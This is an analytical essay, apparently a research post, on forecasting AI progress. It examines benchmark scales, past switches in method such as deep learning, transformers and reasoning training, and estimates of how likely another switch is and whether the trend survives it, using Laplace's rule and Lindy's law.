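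The main benchmark series are less exposed to this problem. ImageNet's organisers scored all entries on the same pictures, and Miller and colleagues confirmed the gains on SQuAD with new questions. Estimates based on comparing a new method with an old one, such as Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers with LSTMs, are more vulnerable because researchers may spend less time tuning the old method.

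### Joining short series on one scale

Many benchmarks last only a few years, so researchers combine them into indexes such as the Epoch Capabilities Index to get a longer trend. That trend can look smoother or more sharply bent than real progress, because benchmark scores don't fully determine how far apart two models' abilities are.

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis, working with support from the research organisation Forethought, argued that there is no good scale for AI capability. Measuring acceleration requires a scale with equal intervals, so that each extra unit means the same amount of improvement. Test scores usually lack the equal intervals of the Celsius scale, because the next ten points may be much harder or easier to gain than the last ten.

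Three ImageNet results show how much this matters. In the table, accuracy is 100% minus the top-5 error, and the log-odds of an accuracy p are ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 88.3% | – | 2.02 | – |
| 2014 | 93.3% | 5.0 | 2.63 | 0.61 |
| 2015 | 96.4% | 3.1 | 3.30 | 0.66 |

Progress slowed in 2015 if we use raw accuracy, but sped up slightly if we use log-odds, since the ratio of right answers to wrong ones grew 1.8-fold in 2014 and 1.9-fold in 2015. Log-odds avoid the ceiling at 100%, but they don't necessarily measure how well a program sees. We could choose a third scale on which the two gains were equal, and all three would rank the systems in the same order.

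The index has the same problem because it assumes an S-shaped curve for every benchmark. On the standard curve, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 50% to 73% each count as one unit of ability. Lewis points out that other curves can fit the scores about as well and give different intervals. He accepts that the choice of curve has little effect on the overall picture. He is more concerned that the benchmarks change along with the models.

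Combining benchmarks into one index usually smooths the record. Scores on a single benchmark tend to rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the ceiling. With the fitted curve, a point gained in the slow parts counts as more progress than a point gained in the fast part, and newer benchmarks take over as older ones reach their limits. This is useful if the slow parts come from the tests, but it could also hide a real slowdown. If models improved less each year while new benchmarks became more sensitive to small differences, scores on the new benchmarks could keep rising quickly, and the index might show steady progress. The statistical model can tell the two explanations apart only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape.

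New benchmarks can also create a bend. In an invented example, models gain one unit a year in general knowledge and three in reasoning. If the old benchmarks give knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20%, the combined score rises by

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units a year.

If new benchmarks reverse the weights, it rises by

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 units a year.

The measured rate almost doubles, although neither skill is improving any faster.

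Lewis thinks something similar may explain part of the acceleration in 2024, when many new tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning appeared. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. METR's time horizon may have a related problem because its tasks come from several collections. Progress sped up when models had completed about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where very short tasks give way to longer ones.

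He calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive. Reasoning training and the new benchmarks arrived at about the same time, so real acceleration would produce much the same pattern. WeirdML showed no acceleration, which fits his explanation, but its short history makes it weak support. His argument still makes the agreement between the index and the time horizon less reassuring, since both trends could have bent for similar reasons.

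The time horizon also shows why it is risky to treat a scale literally. METR's estimate rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that increase was larger than all earlier progress in AI, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with about nine between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.5.

Some forecasts don't need a scale with equal intervals. We can check whether a program reached a certain score by a certain date on any scale that keeps the systems in the same order. But to measure how many years ahead of a trend it was, we have to extend the trend, and the result depends on the scale. Lewis thinks economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, are the least bad summary of progress, although they reflect much besides capability.

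### Famous jumps and quiet switches

Memory can also make the record look rougher than it was. AlexNet and AlphaGo are famous partly because their results were surprising. The AI Impacts survey has a similar bias because it started from suggestions of abrupt progress.

Quiet switches get less attention. For example, none of the six lists of major changes in AI includes the brief period when syntax-based translation systems led. Leaving those systems out makes the switch to neural translation look like a major discontinuity instead of a jump of about two years.

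Expert system methods also remained in use after attention to them faded. Senator reports that the companies that sold tools for building expert systems disappeared, but rule-based processing became a feature of database software from Oracle and other companies. A history that follows only the term "expert systems" will leave this out, because during the early 1990s the term no longer appeared in the titles of papers at the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

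### A review from before the outcomes were known

In January 2017 the mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin reviewed how much deep learning had improved performance in different fields. Her review is a useful check on hindsight bias because she chose her data series before AlphaGo Zero, BERT and reasoning models appeared.

| Field | Her verdict | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Jump | AlexNet was 3 to 6 years ahead, and progress then became faster |
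| Speech | Jump | The record recovered from a plateau and returned to an older trend |
| Go | No clear jump | Later versions of AlphaGo were 11 to 18 years ahead |
| Chess | No jump | Neural networks added two to three years of progress |
| Translation | Unclear | Neural systems were two to three years ahead on a single test |
| Other language tasks | No jump | Pretraining later broke the trend on CoNLL-2003 but not on SQuAD |

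Her verdict on Go changed the most. She relied on Brundage's argument about AlphaGo's resources, which was reasonable for the version that beat Fan Hui but not for the much stronger versions of 2017. Her chess verdict has held up, although she had little evidence about neural networks. Her example was Giraffe, a 2015 program rated 2,412, about as strong as programs from the late 1990s.

She had good reason to see a jump in speech recognition, because deep networks clearly improved on the plateau before them. The improvement looks like catching up only when compared with the older trend. She also thought speech recognition was still far from human accuracy, but the record error rate she gave, 6.3%, was already close to the 5.9% of Microsoft's professional transcribers.

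Constantin's translation scores came from different languages and test sets, so they couldn't have settled the question. The Edinburgh results are better evidence because they come from a single test. On the other language tasks Constantin looked at, including analogies from a college entrance exam, question answering and recognising paraphrases, neural methods did not stand out. That may still be a fair description of deep learning before 2017, because pretraining was a new driver that arrived in 2018. But she also speculated that deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than symbols, and language models have since made that view hard to defend.

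Constantin corrected one of her conclusions after publication. Her original review said that progress in image recognition was levelling off. She added a note explaining that accuracy can't exceed 100%, and that the logarithm of the error rate had improved roughly steadily apart from the jump in 2012.

Hindsight didn't consistently make the history look smoother. Later evidence made the break in speech look smaller, but it showed a larger break in Go and one in language that hadn't been apparent before. An assessment made soon after a switch can change in either direction, so the mild result for reasoning training may change too.

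### A fair sample

A fair sample would start with methods that were important at a certain date, whatever happened to them afterwards. Gill's study of expert systems comes close to this design, because the 1987 catalogue listed the systems before anyone knew which would last. For machine learning, researchers could pick a year such as 2015, list every method that held a major record or appeared in a large share of papers, and follow each one for ten years, including those that stalled and had no successor.

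They would need to choose benchmarks in the same way, from those in use at the starting date. They would then test new systems on the old benchmarks, even after researchers had lost interest in them, and retune the old methods to make each comparison fair. They should also choose the scale, the period that defines the earlier trend and the margin for survival before looking at the later results. Otherwise they could make a smooth trend look like a jump, or the reverse, by changing one of these choices.

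The sample should include work from outside the United States and methods that never had a popular benchmark. Conference proceedings are a practical place to start. Senator counted eight papers with "expert" or "expert system" in their titles at the first AAAI conference in 1980, and 264 that named large language models in 2025. Similar counts for every method in a given year would also include methods that later histories left out.

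## How can this record be turned into a forecast?

A forecaster needs to estimate from this record how likely another switch is within a given time and how likely the trend is to survive it. Simple calculations give about a 47% chance of a switch within the next three years and about a 60% chance that the trend survives. Other reasonable ways of counting give 22% to 82% for a switch and 20% to 90% for survival.

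| Switch | Series | Years ahead of the earlier trend | Slope afterwards | Verdict at five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning in images, 2012 | ImageNet error, log scale | 4 at first, 21 by 2017 | 4.5 times as steep | Broke |
| Deep learning in speech, about 2012 | Switchboard error | 0 to 4 | Faster at first | Survived |
| Neural translation, about 2015 | English–German BLEU | 2 to 3 | Too short to tell | Survived |
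| Search and learning in Go, 2016 | Elo | 5 to 7 at first, 12 to 18 by late 2017 | Much steeper | Broke |
| Search and learning in chess, 2017 | Elo | 2 to 3 | About the same | Survived |
| Transformer, 2017 | Perplexity | 1 to 4 | Perhaps a little steeper | Probably survived |
| Pretraining, 2018 | SQuAD 1.1 and CoNLL-2003 | About 1 on SQuAD, 8 to 13 on CoNLL | Three to four times as steep on CoNLL | Mixed |
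| Reasoning training, 2024 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Under 1 at first, 2 to 3 by June 2026 | About twice as steep | Survived so far |

### When will the next switch come?

The simplest model assumes that switches arrive at a constant average rate, so the next one is equally likely in any year, however long ago the last one was. If there are r switches a year on average, the chance of at least one in the next t years is

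1 − e^(−rt).

Counting three switches in the 14 years since 2012 (deep learning, pretrained transformers and reasoning training) gives a rate of 0.21 a year. At that rate, the chance of another within three years is 47%. But the eight switches in the table fall in six different years, and counting each of those years as one event raises the chance to 72%. Published lists of the big changes differ from each other at least as much as these two counts do.

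| What counts as a switch | Period | Switches a year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, pretrained transformers, reasoning training | 2012–2026 | 0.21 | 47% |
| The same, without the one that starts the period | 2012–2026 | 0.14 | 35% |
| The same three, dated by first publication | 1989–2026 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Scott Alexander's landmarks since 2010 | 2010–2026 | 0.25 | 53% |
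| Scott Alexander's landmarks since 1967 | 1967–2026 | 0.08 | 22% |
| Six years with a switch | 2012–2026 | 0.43 | 72% |
| All eight switches | 2012–2026 | 0.57 | 82% |

The start of the period matters as much as the number of switches. A period that begins with AlexNet is certain to contain at least one switch, so AlexNet's arrival is not evidence of how often switches happen. Leaving it out of the count lowers the chance from 47% to 35%. Dating deep learning to the first trained convolutional network in 1989 lengthens the period to 37 years and halves the chance.

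Even if everyone agreed on three switches in 14 years, the underlying rate would be very uncertain. A standard 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.63 switches a year, which means a chance of between 12% and 85% within three years. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, deal with this by averaging over all the possible rates. If S events happened in T years, and the period starts with the first of them, they recommend

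(1 + t/T)^(−S)

as the chance of no further event in the next t years. They leave out the first event because the period was bound to include it, but add an imaginary one so that the formula still works when there has been only one event.

For three switches, the formula gives a 44% chance of another within three years, and for six it gives 69%. Both are close to the constant-rate results, so the forecast depends far more on what is counted as a switch than on which of these two models is used. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the imaginary event makes the formula overestimate the chance of another event soon when little time has passed and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

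### Lindy's law

Alexander's forecast in Astral Codex Ten uses only the time since the last switch of a similar size. It relies on Lindy's law, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In the version he uses, the median wait until the next switch equals the time since the last one.

Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that this follows from a constant rate that nobody knows. Suppose the yearly rate k could be anything from 0 to some maximum K, with every value equally likely. The chance of no switch by time t is the average of e^(−kt) over those values:

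S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt) ≈ 1/(Kt)

The approximation holds once Kt is large. If t₀ years have already passed without a switch, the chance of getting to time t without one is

S(t)/S(t₀) = t₀/t.

This probability falls to one half when t = 2t₀, so the median remaining wait is t₀. It falls to three quarters when t = 4t₀/3, so there is a one-in-four chance of a switch within the next t₀/3 years. The model assumes that the rate never changes, so a long wait is evidence that the rate was low all along.

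Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before his post, so his median wait for another change of that size is nine years and his 25th percentile is three. For a change as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the figures are 16 years and about five. He concludes that even people who think human-level AI needs a new method as important as these should give a 25% chance that someone develops one within three to five years.

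The forecast changes with the switch a forecaster starts from and the date they give it:

| Last comparable switch | Years passed by 2026 | 25th percentile | Median | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (first publication, 1989) | 37 | 12 | 37 | 8% |
| Deep learning (AlexNet, 2012) | 14 | 4.7 | 14 | 18% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Pretraining (GPT-3, 2020) | 6 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
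| Reasoning training (2024) | 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 60% |

A forecast based only on the time since the last switch ignores the earlier gaps. On Alexander's dates, seven years passed between deep learning and the transformer, and nine more have passed since. If both periods are counted, Ord's assumptions give a (16/(16 + w))² chance of no switch of that size in the next w years. This lowers the median wait from nine years to 6.6 and the 25th percentile from three years to 2.5. Adding earlier events also raises the chance of an early recurrence in Sevilla and Erdil's example of large earthquakes in Chile. They get a 52% chance of another by 2030 using only the latest earthquake, and 62% using the latest three.

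These calculations all belong to one family. When S = 1, Sevilla and Erdil's formula equals Lindy's law. *The Median Residual Lifetime* proves that the median remaining wait rises in a straight line only when the unknown rate follows a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for positive quantities. Adding earlier switches makes the line less steep but keeps it straight.

In another version of Lindy's law, the mean remaining wait, rather than the median, equals the time already passed. Ord points out that the two versions can't both be true. The mean version would cut the median wait for another transformer-sized change to 3.7 years. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that the law holds "on average", but his numbers come from the median version.

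#### How good is a Lindy forecast?

Alexander explains the intuition with a geyser. A passer-by who reads on a sign that it last erupted ten minutes ago should guess that eruptions are minutes apart, because arriving so soon after a very rare eruption would be unlikely. This assumes that the passer-by arrives at a random time, an idea the astrophysicist Richard Gott made famous in 1993. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this assumption doesn't justify using a particular thing's present age to predict how much longer it will last. The assumption is also doubtful for AI, since people are most likely to ask about the next switch just after one has happened or when progress seems to be slowing. Ord's derivation from an unknown rate avoids this assumption, but instead assumes that all rates down to zero are equally plausible at the start.

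Gott tested his method on 44 Broadway plays that were running in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% intervals. But those intervals are wide, running from 1/39 of the time already passed to 39 times that. For another transformer-sized change, the method predicts a wait of between three months and 351 years.

A Lindy forecast can also be right half the time without being very useful. Six years passed between BERT in 2018 and reasoning training in 2024. A forecaster who applied the law throughout would have predicted too short a wait during the first three years and too long a wait during the last three. Ord shows that errors balance this way whatever the true pattern of lifespans, even for human lives, where the law plainly fails.

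Alexander regards the Lindy estimate as an upper bound on the wait. He argues that even if new methods get harder to find, fields usually attract enough extra researchers to keep the time between advances roughly constant, and AI has attracted them unusually fast.

Besiroglu counts one major ability for every thousandfold increase in compute, which suggests a slower pace. In the Patel interview, he estimated that compute could increase tenfold only three or four more times before its cost became a sizeable share of world output. That would give AI about one more major ability before growth in compute had to slow. If new methods also depend on growth in compute, a yearly rate from the past decade will be too high for a decade in which compute grows more slowly.

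### Will the trend survive it?

Laplace's rule of succession turns a small number of outcomes into a probability. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible survival probability p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After S survivals in N switches, the estimate is

(S + 1)/(N + 2).

If the mixed result for pretraining counts as a break, the trend continued through five of eight switches and the estimate is 6/10, or 60%. The updated distribution for p is proportional to p⁵(1 − p)³, and its middle 95% runs from 30% to 86%.

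| Definition of survival | Survived | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years of the old trend | 1 of 8 | 20% | 3–48% |
| Within three years | 4 of 8 | 50% | 21–79% |
| Within five years, pretraining a break | 5 of 8 | 60% | 30–86% |
| Within five years, pretraining a survival | 6 of 8 | 70% | 40–93% |
| No more than five years behind | 8 of 8 | 90% | 66–100% |

Narrowing the margin below five years sharply lowers the estimate, because speech, translation, chess and reasoning training all ended up two to four years ahead of the old trend. Only the transformer stays within a two-year margin, and only on the lower estimates of its benefit. Widening the margin to ten years would change little, because ImageNet and Go exceeded that too.

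Counting by method gives an even less certain answer. Deep learning, search combined with learning, and pretraining each broke the trend on one benchmark and left it intact on another. The estimate is 43% if those three count as breaks, because the trend then survived two of five methods, and 86% if they count as survivals, because it then survived all five.

*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* argues that the uniform prior gives too little weight to very small probabilities, since many processes rarely succeed. That objection makes little difference here, because the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 61% instead of the uniform prior's 60%.

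The verdict on reasoning training is a more serious uncertainty. If the Epoch index keeps rising at its present rate, it will eventually move outside the five-year margin, as ImageNet did. That would leave four survivals in eight and an estimate of 50%.

### Would a new method continue at the old rate?

Alexander argues that a new method will start where language models stop working and progress at the same rate. He thinks AI companies have no reason to risk an untested method while more compute still makes language models better. If more compute stops helping, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try proposals they already have, before progress resumes. A forecaster could therefore extend the present trend without knowing which method will sustain it.

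The record gives mixed support to the idea that new methods arrive when old ones stall. Progress in speech recognition, object detection and finding names in text had slowed before those fields switched methods. But chess programs and recurrent language models were still improving steadily when new methods arrived.

Stalls have also lasted much longer than a few months. Speech recognition made almost no progress on Switchboard for about seven years. Alexander could fairly reply that today's companies have far more money and researchers than the speech groups of the 2000s. But no case in the record shows how quickly such companies can replace a method that has stopped working.

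New methods have usually started above or below the old record. AlexNet and the first AlphaGo started far ahead, while neural translation started behind and took the lead a year later. If statistical translation had stalled during that year, the record would have stayed flat until the neural systems caught up.

A reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten suggests how this could happen again. Some researchers think AI needs to keep learning while people use it, and the commenter argued that such a system would have to be trained that way from the start. If so, companies couldn't build it on top of an existing language model, and it might start well behind existing models. Another reader replied that the missing piece is a suitable architecture, and saw no clear reason why existing models couldn't be adapted.

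The claim about the rate of progress fits chess well and perhaps translation. On ImageNet, Go, CoNLL-2003 and the Epoch index, the slope at least doubled. None of the eight switches was followed by a lasting slowdown that left the record more than five years behind its old trend. Alexander's rule therefore works better as a cautious estimate of progress after a switch than as a central one, though this applies only if a successor appears.

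If a switch has a 47% chance of happening within three years and a 40% chance of breaking the trend, the chance of both is 19%. The chance of both rises to 29% if the rate of switches is based on six in 14 years. The break might become visible only later, as it did on ImageNet.

If no switch comes, the forecast depends on whether the present method keeps working, and the record of past switches doesn't measure that. Alexander applies Lindy's law to this question too. If the current trend in AI began in 2019 and has lasted seven years, it has a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within the next two. He offers this as a default for someone who knows nothing about the causes of the trend, and thinks a good model of those causes would be better.

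### Few cases and many reference classes

*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule assumes independent events, while new technology builds on earlier technology. If the correlation between the eight switches is 0.2, they count as only 3.3 independent cases. The same share of survivals then gives an estimate of 58% instead of 60%, but the 95% interval widens to 19–92%.

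The choice of reference class is also debatable. These eight switches suit a forecast about a single benchmark, since that is mostly what they measure. For a forecast about general AI ability, the closest match is a broad index that spans a switch, and the only such case is reasoning training. One survival in one case gives an estimated survival rate of 67%, with an interval from 16% to 99%. AI Impacts' survey of technology has far more data, but it counted jumps over whole histories rather than outcomes at switches.

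A forecaster could also include drivers that stalled without a successor. Counting two of them as breaks would lower the survival estimate to 50%. No rule determines which reference class is right, so giving the range of estimates from several classes is more informative than defending one number.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, argues that this kind of extrapolation fails because it can't account for methods nobody has thought of yet. He was criticizing Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which compared AI training with biological processes such as the workings of the human brain. From this, Cotra estimated how much compute human-level AI would need and when that compute would be affordable, with a median date of around 2050.

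Yudkowsky replies that when strong AI arrives depends on three things: how much compute is available, how much researchers know about building AI, and how much compute AI needs at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations a second by about 2010, and they did so in 2008. He also wrongly predicted that strong AI would arrive with them. Yudkowsky argues that researchers look for methods that need less compute, so by 2040 they will be using a different method rather than a faster version of today's. He concludes that estimates of how much compute today's method needs won't apply to the new one.

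He tests Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. He writes that if this were true, researchers could match GPT-2 with pre-transformer techniques and about twice the compute, and could build a professional-level Go program with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

The evidence supports him on both. Ho and colleagues' interval for the transformer's gain starts at a factor of 3.3, and the experiments with small models suggest a much larger gain. In Go, the 2006 champion program was about 2,700 rating points below the first AlphaGo. At 100 points for each doubling of computation, it would have needed 27 doublings to close that gap, or more than 100 million processors in place of one.

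This argument is strongest against forecasts that calculate how much compute one particular method needs. A trend in record scores already includes the effects of past changes in method, so extrapolating it doesn't require the current method to last. Yudkowsky objects to this too, because people looking back can always find some trend that the results followed, but nobody can tell in advance which trend they will pick.

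The verdicts in the first table are open to this criticism. In speech recognition and reasoning training, the trend survived when measured from an older starting point, but not from the nearly flat stretch that came later. If both count as breaks, because a forecaster would have extended the most recent trend, then the trend survived in only three of the eight cases: translation, chess and the transformer. That gives an estimate of 40%, with an interval from 14% to 70%. Anyone who uses the 60% figure should therefore write down now which trend they are extending, and from what date.

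Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* defends extrapolation with the results since 2020. Alexander counts only two kinks in the history of AI progress: training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and time horizons began to rise faster around 2024. He doesn't think either was the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind. In his view, Cotra's forecast gave too late a date mainly because she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's later figure was 200%. With smaller errors also corrected, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that she and a later model by Tom Davidson had assumed, a difference of more than 200-fold over five years. With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

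This is only a partial defence, because a trend can continue through a switch and still produce a bad forecast if the forecaster measured its slope on the wrong task. Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress largely on image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, and progress in language models was much faster. This error fits Yudkowsky's claim that nobody could reliably graph knowledge of how to build AI. The 200% figure is also disputed, because part of it may reflect an advantage of the transformer that grows with scale.

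Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that more switches will come. He thinks three decades is long enough for several large ones, but writes that he is much less confident about when the next will happen. His objection therefore weakens the survival estimate more than the rough estimate of the chance of a switch.

### Research concentrated on one approach

Forecasters who extend a past rate also assume that researchers are still exploring as many alternatives as before. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that researchers are exploring fewer. They use interviews, archives and computational analysis of the field up to 2021 to describe how AI research came to concentrate on building ever larger deep learning models at the expense of other approaches.

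Koch and Peterson trace the field's reliance on benchmarks to the late 1980s, when US government funders, disappointed with earlier AI research, began to demand measurable progress on practical tasks. Benchmarks gave researchers quick, clear feedback and made it easy for newcomers to contribute. They also rewarded predictive accuracy over other qualities, such as being easy to explain or cheap to run. Deep learning benefited more than other methods from larger datasets and faster chips, and large technology companies then invested heavily in both. Koch and Peterson credit this system with rapid progress but argue that it discourages researchers from exploring methods that don't yet score well.

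A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each candidate method has an independent 5% chance a year of taking over as the main driver. With n candidates, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

If each candidate to replace the current driver of progress independently has a 5% chance of succeeding in a given period, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64% with twenty candidates and 23% with five. The 5% is invented, and twenty candidates would produce switches far more often than the record shows, so only the comparison between the two results is informative. If the number of serious alternatives has fallen since 2012, a forecast that uses the average rate of switches over the whole period will be too high.

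The result also depends on what happens to the researchers who would have worked on the other fifteen methods. If they join the five that remain, giving each four times the effort and the equivalent of four chances a year, the total stays at 64%. If they all work on improving language models instead, it falls to 23%. Koch and Peterson's account is closer to the second case. It also casts doubt on Alexander's expectation of a short delay, because companies can turn quickly to alternative methods only if someone has been developing them.
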